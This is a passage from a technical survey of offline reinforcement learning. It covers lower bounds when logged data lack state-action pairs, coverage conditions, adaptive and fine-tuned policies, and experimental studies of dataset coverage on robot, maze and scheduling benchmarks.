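The rewards in brackets apply in the versions where x and y swap roles. The logging policy chooses left and right equally often and always ends with z. The optimal policy takes the better first action and then z, so it uses only logged pairs.

Both final states and all the middle states have an optimal value of 1. The only unknowns in Q* are which first action is better and which of x and y is the bad one, so there are four possible functions. The class is complete because T uses only the best value at the next stage, which is the same for all four.

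The learner can identify the better first action in two ways. It can compare the average first rewards, which takes on the order of 1/Δ² records. It can also find a middle state that appears both in a record of the first action and in a record of the move to K or L, which takes on the order of √S records. If it has too few records for either method, it has to guess.

A wrong first action would lose only Δ, a negligible amount, if the learner knew how to act in K. But x and y never appear in the data. As shown earlier, a learner that cannot tell which of them is the bad one does best to keep to the logged action, z, which earns nothing in K. A wrong first action therefore loses 1 + Δ, and guessing loses half of that on average. The loss is this large because the data omit x and y, even though the optimal policy never uses either of them.

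To find the dependence on the target loss ε, the proof lets an episode reach this problem only with probability 4ε. The number of records needed is then at least of order

(1/ε) × min(√S, 1/Δ²)

With ε = 0.01, Δ = 0.01 and 100 million states, this is about a million records, ignoring constants.

Recording whole episodes would make this particular problem easy, because each episode would show which final state follows which first action. The paper prevents this by using a longer chain of middle states, where half the logged actions move the agent to a random state in either group. In almost every logged episode, the final state is then no longer connected to the first action. The number of episodes needed is at least of order min(2ᴴ, √S, 1/Δ²)/ε, divided by a polynomial in H.

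### Missing pairs or too few records

These results describe two different obstacles. If the optimal policy needs unseen pairs whose outcomes the logged pairs do not determine, some loss remains however many records are collected from the same source. In other problems, unlimited records would remove the loss, and the lower bound is on the number of records needed.

| Problem | Does the optimal policy need unseen pairs? | Loss with unlimited records |
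|---|---|---|
| Single decision at u | Yes | Remains |
| "Stop" or "enter", with one feature | Yes | Remains |
| Special states, by Wang and colleagues | Yes | Disappears |
| Unreachable states, by Foster and colleagues | No | Disappears |
| "Left" or "right", with x, y and z | No | Disappears |

The last two rows are consistent with MOReL's guarantee, whose lasting term is zero here because the optimal policy never uses an unseen pair in either problem. A learner that treats each state separately will eventually succeed, but the number of records it needs grows with the number of states. A function class is meant to avoid this growth.

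Zanette's problems belong with the first two rows whenever the set of logged pairs is fixed and leaves out the decisive caps. More records of those pairs would not change this, but records of suitable new pairs would.

### Conditions under which a moderate amount of data is enough

*On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* compares the combinations of assumptions in the next table. "Enough" means the required number of records is polynomial in the horizon, the coverage coefficient, the inverse of the target loss and the logarithm of the class size, regardless of the number of states.

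| The class contains | Bellman complete? | The data cover | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q* | Not required | All actions and all possible next states | Yes |
| The value function of every policy | Not required | All policies | No |
| Q* | Yes | All policies | Yes |
| The value function of every policy | Yes | The optimal policy | Yes |
| Q*, in a linear class | Yes | The optimal policy | Yes |
| Q*, in a general class | Yes | The optimal policy | No |

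The first row requires unusually broad data. Mao and colleagues explain that the logging policy has to try every action in every state, and that the data have to contain possible next states in proportion to their transition probabilities. Such data would include the state Z and the final actions x and y, and the two constructions rely on these being missing.

For the last row, the paper also gives extra conditions that make learning possible. It splits the loss into two parts. The estimation part depends on how closely the data identify Q*, and the decision part on how badly a policy can do while several candidates for Q* remain. Any of three assumptions limits the decision part:

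- In every state, the best action is better than every other action by at least a fixed gap. The number of records needed then depends on the gap but not on the number of states. The problem with x, y and z has a gap of Δ, and it becomes harder as Δ shrinks.
- With continuous actions, the value falls at some minimum rate as the action moves away from the best one.
- The objective includes a suitable penalty for departing from a reference policy. The best policy then changes gradually with the estimated values, instead of jumping from one action to another. The loss, measured with the penalty included, falls below ε after on the order of C*/ε² records, but the constants grow as the penalty gets weaker.

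Bellman completeness is one way to limit the estimation part. Another is a second function class that contains the ratio of the optimal policy's occupancy to the data distribution. Either can be combined with any of the three assumptions above.

The third way requires the data to cover policies rather than pairs. It applies to MDPs of low Bellman rank, where the average difference between a candidate f and Tf along a policy's path is the inner product of two d-dimensional vectors, one for the policy and one for the candidate. If the data come from several policies, the optimal policy's vector only has to be a linear combination of theirs. For example, if two logging policies with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) each supply half the data, and the optimal policy's vector is (0.6, 0.8), the coverage coefficient is 2, even if the optimal policy uses pairs that neither logging policy tried.

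This approach also requires each sample to contain two independent transitions from the same logging policy. The paper proves that a polynomial number of samples can be too few if the data have only single transitions, or if they cover the optimal policy's state-action pairs but not its vector.

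## Can interaction after training recover the lost value?

After training ends, a policy still observes the results of its actions. A policy with memory can use this information later in the same episode, and a learner allowed to collect new episodes can use it in the next one. How much this information helps with state-action pairs missing from the dataset depends largely on whether a wrong action can be undone.

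### Crossing the chain with memory

Stationary policies fail on the chain that Kidambi and colleagues built because they keep repeating the same mistakes. A policy that remembers which actions have failed makes each mistake only once. The calculation below is not in their paper.

The dataset shows the right action in state 1 and one wrong action in state 2. That leaves two possible right actions in state 2 and three in each of states 3 to k. Transitions are deterministic, so a single try shows whether an action leads forward. The policy therefore makes at most one mistake in state 2 and two in each later state, or 2k − 3 in total.

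If a wrong action leads one step back, each mistake takes two steps, one to make it and one to return. The policy then reaches the last state within

k + 2(2k − 3) = 5k − 6

steps. If a wrong action leads back to the start, a mistake in state j takes j steps, and the limit is k² + 2k − 4. Both limits are polynomial in k, and k grows only with the logarithm of the effective horizon. The table gives the policy's worst-case loss as a share of what a stationary policy loses in its own worst version.

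| Effective horizon | k | Steps, if mistakes lead one step back | Share of loss left | Steps, if mistakes lead to the start | Share of loss left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 69 | 339 | 24% | 4,895 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 92 | 454 | 3.6% | 8,644 | 57% |
| 100,000 | 115 | 569 | 0.45% | 13,451 | 12% |
| 1,000,000 | 138 | 684 | 0.05% | 19,316 | 1.9% |

Each step of delay loses at most R. Under the one-step rule, the delay is at most four steps for every unseen pair on the optimal path, and the expected discounted number of such pairs is ε/(1−γ), where ε is the optimal policy's unseen occupancy. The loss is therefore at most

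4Rε/(1−γ)

Under the other rule, the 4 becomes k + 2. Both rules remove one of the two factors of the effective horizon, though the second leaves a logarithm. The published bound grows almost with the square of the horizon, so on the chain it holds only for policies without memory.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Memory does not help in the single-decision problem, because the agent cannot correct a wrong action. The lower bound that is quadratic in the horizon therefore holds for every policy, including those with memory.

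Irreversibility is a matter of degree. Suppose the bad state returns the agent to u after c steps. With two unseen actions, the best a learner can do is pick one at random and switch if it fails. In at least one version, any learner's first choice is wrong at least half the time, so it loses at least

(p/2) × [2R(γ + γ² + … + γᶜ) + γᶜ⁺¹R]

For γ = 0.99, R = 1 and p = 0.1, the loss is 0.99 if the agent is stuck for 10 steps, 6.3 if it is stuck for 100, and 9.9 if it never gets out. A mistake that takes several effective horizons to undo is about as bad as a permanent one, while one that takes a small fraction of a horizon is nearly harmless.

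The policy must also try the unseen action. At the clinic, MOReL's planner would give acute patients drug A at every visit, so it would never collect data on how B affects them.

### Training a policy to adapt

*Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues, 2022) starts from the Bayesian learner, which assigns probabilities to the MDPs that fit its data. The true MDP remains uncertain during an episode, but observations change these probabilities. The policy with the highest average value therefore generally depends on the episode's history, even though each MDP on its own has an optimal stationary policy.

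Ghosh and colleagues' proof that memory can make a large difference also uses a chain. The agent starts in the middle, with n states on either side, and loses 1 at every step until it finds the exit. The exit is equally likely to be at either end, and no logged episode reached either one. With memory, the agent can walk to one end and, if the exit is not there, turn round and walk to the other. That takes n or 3n steps, for an average of 2n. Without memory, the agent's choices cannot depend on whether it has already visited an end, and the paper proves that it needs at least n²/2 steps on average.

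This chain is also reversible. For n = 10, the averages are 20 steps with memory and at least 50 without. The lower bound of 50 is loose, since a policy that tosses a fair coin at every state between the ends averages 300 steps. An agent that knew where the exit was would need 10 steps, so with memory the missing information adds only 10.

Their algorithm, APE-V, trains several value functions on the same data and treats each as a hypothesis about the environment. During an episode, it gives less weight to those that fit the observed rewards and next states poorly. The policy takes the current weights as an input, so its behaviour changes with new evidence.

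In one test, a room has four doors, and a photograph shows which one is unlocked. Policies without memory that misclassified the photograph kept trying the same locked door. APE-V tried another door, and often succeeded even when only one of its value functions had classified the photograph correctly. A cautious policy built from the same kind of ensemble did worse than a single value function. It sometimes stood still because that was the only action to which no value function gave a low value.

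The gains elsewhere were smaller. After training on 1,000 mazes, APE-V solved 79% of new ones, compared with 75% for a cautious policy. With 200 training mazes, APE-V solved 31% and the cautious policy 23%. Ghosh and colleagues call the improvement on D4RL, a standard set of offline benchmarks, relatively minor. They suggest that D4RL's datasets are seldom consistent with several plausible hypotheses.

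They also expect no gain when the dataset has no data at all on part of the state-action space. In their example of a driver choosing between main roads and side streets, adaptation helps if the dataset has a few trips along side streets, but not if it has none. In principle, a Bayesian learner could still explore a street with no records if its prior gave the street a good enough chance of being faster, but value functions trained without any such records have little basis for estimating that chance.

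*From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* extends the argument to policies that are trained further after the offline stage. It recommends keeping a non-negligible probability on actions outside the data, because later training often reweights what a policy already does and rarely discovers new behaviour. If the offline stage almost rules out an action, later training may never recover it.

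This advice is sound when the policy can correct its mistakes. When it can't, the earlier limit of about ε/(1−γ) applies to the probability of taking an unseen, possibly disastrous action. The paper notes that adaptive policies can also be made risk-averse, which would lower that probability further.

### Spending new episodes on the gaps

Each episode starts afresh, so a mistake in one does not harm the next. In the single-decision problem with ten unseen actions, γ = 0.99, R = 1 and p = 0.1, a learner that tries the actions in random order makes 4.5 mistakes on average before it finds the right one. Each mistake loses 198 in value, for a total of 891. An offline learner that keeps guessing at random loses 17.8 per episode, so it loses the same amount after 50 episodes and keeps losing value after that. In a clinic, however, each mistake made while learning would harm a patient.

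The new episodes have to include the missing actions. More episodes from the logging policy would add nothing.

Wagenmaker and Pacchiano study how few new episodes a learner needs if the logged data are free. The example mentioned earlier, in which the data omit two of three actions in one state, is part of their answer. Write α for the target accuracy. An episode passes through one of two states and ends after the choice made there:

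- In the well-recorded state, the actions are so similar that finding the best one takes on the order of 1/α² records of each. The dataset has enough.
- In the other state, a few tries of each action would reveal the best one, but the dataset contains only one of the three. A good policy gets there with probability √α.

As before, a learner with only the dataset loses on the order of √α, far more than the target. A learner with only new episodes needs on the order of 1/α² of them, and uses nearly all of them to relearn what the dataset already shows. The paper's algorithm uses both the dataset and new episodes, and needs at most on the order of 1/α^1.6 new episodes.

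For α = 0.0001, the offline loss is at least 0.0019, or 19 times the target. Ignoring constants, the online learner needs 100 million episodes and the combined one needs 2.5 million, which is probably still far more than necessary. A learner that started with a way to reach the neglected state would get there about once in 100 episodes and would need only a few visits. The algorithm sets aside most of the 2.5 million episodes for learning how to reach the places it will explore, and Wagenmaker and Pacchiano leave open how far that number can be reduced.

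### A measure of what remains to be explored

Their general result is for MDPs whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features. In a finite MDP, the measure takes a simpler form. Fix a step of the episode, and let N(s, a) be the number of records of a pair at that step. Suppose the learner runs T new episodes with an exploration policy that visits the pair at that step with probability x(s, a). For any policy π, let d(s, a) be its own probability of visiting the pair then. The uncertainty that remains about π is

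Σ d(s, a)² / (N(s, a) + T × x(s, a))

Wagenmaker and Pacchiano divide this by the square of π's suboptimality, or by α² if that is larger, because a learner needs less precision to reject a bad policy than to choose between good ones. They then choose the exploration policy that minimizes the largest result over all policies π. The number of new episodes required for that step is the smallest T that brings this minimized value below 1/β, where β depends mainly on the number of features and the length of an episode.

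Suppose the dataset covers everything very well except one missing state-action pair, which good policies reach with probability w. If the exploration policy also reaches it with probability w, the sum is about w²/(Tw) = w/T, so T has to be about βw/α². A missing pair that good policies reach in one episode in a hundred therefore requires about a hundredth as much new data as one they reach in every episode.

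Wagenmaker and Pacchiano prove that, for suitable classes of problems and datasets, every algorithm needs at least as many new episodes as this measure specifies. Their algorithm needs no more than that, up to factors of the episode length, logarithmic factors and the 1/α^1.6 term.

The measure includes every policy, not just the optimal one as C* does, because the learner must guarantee that its policy is within α of the best. Data that cover the optimal policy can be enough to find it, but the learner also needs data about other policies to rule out that one of them is better.

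### How many new episodes the uncovered part needs

*Reward-agnostic Fine-tuning* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) gives a more explicit formula for finite MDPs. The formula allows the data to miss a share σ of the optimal policy's occupancy, averaged over the H steps of an episode. The partial concentrability coefficient C*(σ) is the largest ratio of the optimal policy's occupancy to the data distribution's on the remaining state-action pairs, with the excluded pairs chosen to make that ratio as small as possible. C*(0) is the ordinary coefficient C*, and C*(σ) can be small even when C* is infinite.

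With S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, their algorithm comes within α of the optimum if, up to constants and logarithms,

- logged and new episodes together number at least H³ × S × C*(σ)/α², and
- new episodes number at least H³ × S × A × min(Hσ, 1)/α².

Hσ is the average number of times per episode that the optimal policy uses an excluded pair, so the probability that an episode reaches an excluded pair is at most Hσ. The corresponding factor in the discounted bounds is occupancy divided by 1−γ.

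Take 100 states, 10 actions, 20 steps, σ = 0.001, C*(σ) = 2 and a target of α = 1 on a scale from 0 to 20:

| Data available | Episodes needed, ignoring constants and logarithms |
|---|---|
| Logged only | No number is enough if C* is infinite |
| New only | 8 million |
| Both | 1.6 million in total, of which at least 160,000 new |

The dataset reduces the number of new episodes needed by a factor of 50. If the optimal policy used excluded pairs once per episode on average (σ = 0.05 here), the formula would give the same number of new episodes as learning without the dataset.

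Like the occupancy bound, the formula overstates gaps that the optimal policy uses repeatedly. If each patient at the clinic makes ten visits and B cures acute patients, σ is 0.02 and Hσ is 0.2. If B only controls the illness, acute patients need it at every visit, so Hσ is 2 and the formula gives no saving, although the gap still affects only one patient in five.

The algorithm uses a third of the new episodes to estimate which states policies reach, a third to imitate the logged data and a third to explore. It then runs a pessimistic planner on the imitation and exploration episodes and the half of the logged data that it did not use to design them. It does not require σ, and it does not need the rewards until the end.

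The formula holds only when both kinds of data exceed thresholds that do not depend on α. One condition in the proof requires at least H¹⁸ × S¹⁴ × A¹⁴ new episodes, which is about 10⁶⁵ in the example above. So the result describes how the requirement scales when α is extremely small, and 160,000 is not a usable sample size.

Even so, its dependence on problem size compares well with earlier work. Li and colleagues calculate that the guarantee of Wagenmaker and Pacchiano becomes H⁷ × S² × A²/α² in a finite MDP. They also explain why their result is consistent with a 2021 theorem by Xie and colleagues that mixing episodes from a fixed reference policy with freely chosen ones has no worst-case advantage. The advantage here requires a small σ with a moderate C*(σ), which the worst-case problems lack.

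### When one number describes the dataset

A more recent result combines the two kinds of data in a single term. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Augmenting Online RL with Offline Data is All You Need*, analyse an algorithm that explores optimistically, using logged and new data together, and chooses its final policy pessimistically. With N₀ logged and N₁ new episodes, its loss is at most of order

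1/√(N₀/C + N₁)

where C compares how uncertain the data leave the optimal policy's value with how uncertain they leave the logging policy's. It is the square of the ratio of the two uncertainties. The logged data are thus worth N₀/C new episodes. They prove a lower bound of the same form for a problem with two actions and linear rewards.

Under this formula, unseen pairs limit how many new episodes the dataset can replace. Suppose a missing pair leaves the optimal policy's value uncertain by a fixed amount v, while uncertainty about the logging policy falls like b/√N₀. Then C is N₀v²/b², and N₀/C is b²/v², which does not grow with the dataset. With b = 1 and v = 0.1, the dataset replaces 100 new episodes, however many it contains. Reaching a loss of 0.01 then takes 9,900 new episodes instead of 10,000, again ignoring constants.

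The other two results show much more benefit from the same kind of dataset because they treat the state-action pairs it covers separately from those it lacks. Huang and colleagues write that earlier bounds with separate terms for the two parts are usually looser than theirs. But those earlier bounds are tighter when the dataset is large and its gap is small. This is consistent with the lower bound from Huang and colleagues, which only shows that some problem is as hard as their formula implies.

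They also consider the total value lost during the new episodes, rather than the quality of the final policy. This total depends partly on how well the logged data cover suboptimal policies. Data from an optimal policy may not reduce it at all, because the learner does not know the policy is optimal and still has to try alternatives. In a simulation with 5 states, 10 actions and 3 steps, a learner that started with 1,000 episodes from an optimal policy lost slightly more while exploring than one that started with no data. The optimistic rule directed the learner with data to the actions with the fewest records, which were the bad ones.

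## Do experiments show the predicted loss?

In experiments, learned policies tend to be worse when the data lack what a good policy needs, as the theory predicts. But nobody appears to have tested whether the loss is proportional to E[γᵀ] or to the optimal policy's unseen occupancy, because the available studies measure coverage in other ways.

### MOReL's own test

Kidambi and colleagues tested MOReL on four simulated robots that learn to move forward. For each robot they collected two datasets of equal size, one with an untrained policy that acts at random and one with a partly trained policy. The table gives the average return of MOReL's learned policies over five random seeds.

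| Robot | Learned from random data | Learned from partly trained data | Return of the partly trained policy itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,354 | 3,642 | About 1,000 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,698 | 6,028 | About 4,000 |
| Walker2d | 1,290 | 3,709 | About 1,000 |
| Ant | 1,001 | 3,663 | About 1,000 |

Data from the partly trained policy led to better policies for every robot, by a factor of 1.5 on Hopper and 3.7 on Ant. Kidambi and colleagues present this as a check on their claim that no learner can find a near-optimal policy when the data miss part of what the optimal policy does.

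The result fits the claim, but the two datasets differ in quality as well as coverage, and either difference could explain the lower returns. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020) points out that a random policy covers the actions well, but only in the states it can reach. A robot that moves at random seldom builds up speed, so its records probably contain few of the states that a good policy visits. They also contain few examples of good behaviour.

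Kidambi and colleagues did not measure how much a good policy would rely on state-action pairs missing from the datasets. Counting the missing pairs would not show this, because the states are continuous and almost every exact pair is missing from both datasets. A better measure would have been how soon a good policy reaches pairs on which the predictions of MOReL's four networks disagree.

The returns also depend on the algorithm. On the random Hopper dataset in the D4RL benchmark, MOReL scored 53.6 on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a pessimistic method that lowers the estimated values of actions outside the data, scored 10.8. Both methods trained on the same data, so missing state-action pairs alone cannot account for CQL's lower score.

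### Counting the pairs in a dataset

In *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Schweighofer and colleagues (2021) measured coverage and quality separately. They built 150 datasets from six deterministic environments, using random, expert, noisy expert and mixed policies as well as the full training history of an online learner. They then trained nine algorithms on each dataset with five seeds, for 6,750 runs in all. Their coverage measure, SACo, is the number of distinct state-action pairs in a dataset divided by the number in the online learner's training history, which is the same size. Their quality measure is the average return of the recorded episodes, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best online policy scores 1.

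Algorithms without pessimism, such as the deep Q-network (DQN), needed a dataset with high coverage to find a good policy, while behaviour cloning needed high-quality data. Algorithms that keep the learned policy close to the data did well if either coverage or quality was high.

Expert data had low coverage by this measure, although they contain most of the state-action pairs the optimal policy uses. The theory predicts that a pessimistic learner will lose little on such data, and the results match. DQN's failures on expert data must have another cause, most likely that it overestimates the value of actions missing from the data.

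SACo gives every state-action pair equal weight, so, like an infinite C*, it cannot indicate how large the loss is. In the clinic example, SACo is the same whether one patient in five or one in a million is acute.

Santos, Carvalho and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation*, measured the distance between each dataset's distribution and the occupancy of the nearest optimal policy, which is closer to the quantity in the bounds. Across six environments, including two small grid worlds, returns fell as this distance grew. They also repeated the experiment after adding records until every state-action pair appeared at least once. This greatly improved DQN but made little difference to CQL.

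Even with every pair in the data, returns fell as the distance grew. The environments were almost deterministic, so one record per pair was nearly enough to work out the optimal policy exactly. The remaining loss therefore came from the learning algorithms, which used approximate value functions. Santos and colleagues suggest that unbalanced data prevented value estimates from spreading between states. Missing pairs did not always lower returns. In one grid world, DQN reached the best possible return using a dataset with 87% of the pairs.

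### Changing the task but not the data

The same dataset can cover one task's optimal policy and miss another's. In *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data* (2022), Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues used this to vary how relevant the data were to the task. They collected data from simulated robots, recalculated the rewards for a new task, and trained offline on the relabeled data.

One comparison trained a two-legged walker on a million transitions, either from learning to stand or from exploring without any reward. TD3, an algorithm with no offline safeguards, did 106% better with the exploratory data on average across standing, walking, running and flipping. The standing data worked well for standing but not for the other tasks. In a mix of the two with the same total size, TD3 did almost as well on new tasks with 25% exploratory data as with 100%.

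Exploration did not always help. When a robot arm had to reach a target, random movement produced better data than any of the eight exploration methods, which sent the arm into useless positions outside its workspace. This fits the theory, in which state-action pairs matter only if a good policy uses them. But Yarats and colleagues did not calculate how much of the optimal policy's occupancy was missing from the data for any task.

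### A case where random data are best

Scheduling makes the loss easier to measure because good solvers can find optimal or nearly optimal schedules. van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang (2025), in *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality*, trained a pessimistic algorithm to assign factory jobs to machines. The table compares three of their datasets, and its last column shows how much longer the learned policy's schedules took than the best known ones.

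| Source of the data | Schedules per problem | Coverage (SACo) | Quality | Excess length of learned schedules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple dispatching rules | 16 | 1 | 0.58 | 12.3% |
| Genetic algorithm | 200 | 3.0 | 0.89 | 13.1% |
| Random choices | 100 | 7.7 | 0.58 | 10.7% |

The random data had the most coverage and led to the best policy. Across these datasets, a combined dataset and some variants of the rule-based data, the rank correlation between coverage and excess length was −0.946. Quality had no significant correlation with excess length. The coverage figures need some care because the datasets differ in size, and SACo is normally used to compare datasets of equal size. But size does not fully explain the differences in coverage, since the genetic algorithm produced twice as many schedules as the random method and covered fewer than half as many state-action pairs.

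Random data work here partly because even a random scheduler assigns every job and so reaches the late stages of the problem. Van Remmerden and colleagues tested this explanation by giving each recorded schedule a 10% chance of being cut off at every step. A 50-step schedule was then recorded to the end only about once in 200 times, so the data contained few late decisions. In a smaller version of the experiment, the excess length rose from about 12% to 39% with random data and to 27% with data from dispatching rules.

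This experiment is close to a controlled deletion of part of the state-action space, and the loss is large. The deletion also removed about four fifths of the records, but the same algorithm could learn good policies from a few per cent of the original data, so the smaller dataset probably explains little of the loss. The experiment did not include a calculation of how often the optimal schedule needs the deleted state-action pairs.

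### Where results stand now

Coverage also helped in more recent experiments. *Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL* (2025) trained models that adapt to a new task from a record of earlier attempts. All methods improved when the training data covered more tasks and included more learning histories for each.

In the largest recent comparison, *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, tuning each algorithm separately for each dataset. An imitation method that predicts short sequences of actions ranked first overall on continuous control, and behaviour cloning restricted to the better-scoring episodes ranked first on Atari games. Neither method estimates long-run values, so copying good behaviour was often enough on these datasets.

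Omi and colleagues score policies relative to the dataset, while the bounds measure suboptimality relative to an optimal policy. A score of 1 equals the average return in the dataset, and their "optimality gap" is the average shortfall below 1. A policy can therefore have a gap of zero and still be far from optimal. At the clinic, a learner that matched the doctors' value of 6 would have no gap, although the optimal value is 9.8.

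Rankings also depend on the choice of datasets. When Omi and colleagues drew random groups of ten from their 57 continuous-control datasets, the overall winner lost first place on both summary measures in about a quarter of the groups. With groups of 20, this happened in 15%. An algorithm can therefore look best on a benchmark of about a dozen datasets by chance, or because the datasets were selected to favor it.

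### Do the benchmarks hide the worst case?

Xiao and colleagues, who proved the theorem on passive data collection, object that promising results almost always come from data produced by a noisy version of a near-optimal policy. Such data contain good behaviour and small departures from it, which is what a pessimistic algorithm needs. They call this practice unrealistic and warn that it encourages algorithms that depend on it. They also cite a criticism that benchmarks omit the obvious comparison with the same policy without the noise. Without that comparison, an algorithm may appear to improve on its data when it has only removed noise that the experimenters added.

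Imitation methods succeeded in the study by Omi and colleagues, which gives the objection some support. But "almost always" is too strong for the standard benchmarks. The partly trained policies that produced MOReL's test data were far from optimal, since MOReL achieved more than three times their return on three of the four robots. D4RL also includes random data and data from mediocre policies. Researchers still use these datasets. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026), for instance, tests a new method on three simulated robots with six datasets each, ranging from random behaviour to the full training history of a policy.

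Offline reinforcement learning can do well on mediocre data for reasons that have little to do with learning from rewards. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 policies, many of them with rewards deliberately set to zero, drawn at random or reversed in sign. On several datasets, policies trained on these wrong rewards still did better than the policy that had collected the data, and a few did better than policies trained on the true rewards.

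Li and colleagues attribute this to the combination of pessimism and the way episodes in the data end. A Hopper episode stops when the robot falls, and a pessimistic learner avoids situations that the data do not continue from. It therefore learns to stay upright, which on Hopper usually also raises the return. HalfCheetah episodes all last 1,000 steps, so there is no such advantage, and policies trained there with wrong rewards mostly did no better than the data. Li and colleagues prove that many pessimistic algorithms, including MOReL, have this "survival instinct".

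They recommend training with wrong rewards as a control. If an algorithm scores just as well with wrong rewards as with correct ones, its benchmark score is not evidence that it can find high-reward behaviour. They add that when rewards are wrong, diverse data can reduce performance because it offers more ways to survive without doing the task. Yarats and colleagues found that diverse data helped, but they used correct rewards.

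The reply to Xiao and colleagues is that real data often have the same favourable bias. Li and colleagues note that in robotics and healthcare, qualified people usually make the decisions, or someone intervenes before a disaster. Staying close to the data is then sensible, and the loss can be much smaller than in the worst case. Li and colleagues warn that the bias can also be unfavourable, in which case even correct rewards do not lead to the right behaviour.

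This reply does not contradict the lower bound, because the theory in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* assumes that the data cover everything the optimal policy does, and the bound applies when they do not. The reply amounts to a claim that the support gap is often small in practice. That may be true of a well-run hospital, but nobody can tell from its records whether a drug it never tried would have been better.

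Real experts, unlike benchmark experts, also seldom add random noise to their decisions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* says that a fixed rule is hard to improve on using its own data, because each state appears with only one action. Data from a noisy benchmark expert can therefore resemble hospital data in quality and still cover the alternative actions much better.

Results from one kind of data may not carry over to another. Omi and colleagues compared how algorithms rank on data from people, scripts, cloned policies and reinforcement learning. The average agreement between rankings was only about 0.17, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. When the datasets were instead split at random into groups of the same sizes, agreement was slightly higher, at 0.26. Reinforcement learning had produced 32 of the 57 continuous-control datasets, and people only seven.

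### An experiment that would test proportionality

A direct test needs a small finite MDP that the experimenter knows completely, so that they can calculate the optimal policy, E[γᵀ] and the exact loss of any learned policy. Rewards and transitions should be deterministic so that noise cannot affect the results.

The experimenter would start with a dataset that contains every state-action pair, delete all records of some pairs, and add copies of the remaining records to keep the size constant. After each deletion, the experimenter would train several algorithms on the resulting dataset and plot their loss against E[γᵀ].

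*Sample Efficient Active Algorithms for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) partly shows how to test for this loss. It removes rectangular regions from maze datasets to make easy, medium and hard versions. It drops trajectories that enter a region or cuts them short, marking the cut as a timeout so that a learner does not treat it as the end of the task. But it also discards whole episodes at random, leaving only 7–10% of the data. Dataset size and coverage fall together, so the effect of coverage alone is unclear.

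Suppose the clinic treats ten illnesses, each affecting 2% of new patients, and B cures all of them. For five illnesses A does nothing, and for the other five it earns 0.89 at each visit, nearly as much as being well. With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, a pessimistic planner would have these losses:

| Deleted records | E[γᵀ] | Hitting-time bound | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, for all ten illnesses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
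| B, for the five where A does nothing | 0.1 | 2 | 0.9 |
| B, for the five where A is nearly as good | 0.1 | 2 | 0.01 |
| B, for five chosen at random | 0.1 | 2 | 0.455 on average |

As in the earlier versions of the clinic, the same E[γᵀ] can occur with very different losses, so a single plot could be far from a straight line even if the theory is right. But if the deleted illnesses are chosen at random, the average loss rises by 0.091 for each one deleted.

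To test the worst case, an experimenter could build an MDP with ten copies of the decision at u, each with two possible right actions. One episode in a hundred would start at each copy. The experimenter would assign the right actions at random and delete the records of both candidates at some of the copies. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, deleting the records at one more copy raises E[γᵀ] by 0.01. This should raise the average loss by 0.99 for a learner that guesses between the two actions and by 1.98 for one that keeps to the logged action. No learner can have a lower average loss than the one that guesses.

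For an exact planner, these results follow from arithmetic. Running the experiment would show whether practical algorithms follow the same pattern, since their errors could hide it or add to it. The experiment needs the row with no deletions as a control, because Santos and colleagues found losses even when the data included every state-action pair.

The same experiment could compare hitting time with occupancy. If B only controlled the illnesses where A does nothing, instead of curing them, occupancy would be ten times higher, but the loss in the third row would rise only from 0.9 to 1. The results for the two versions would therefore nearly coincide when plotted against E[γᵀ] but be far apart when plotted against occupancy.
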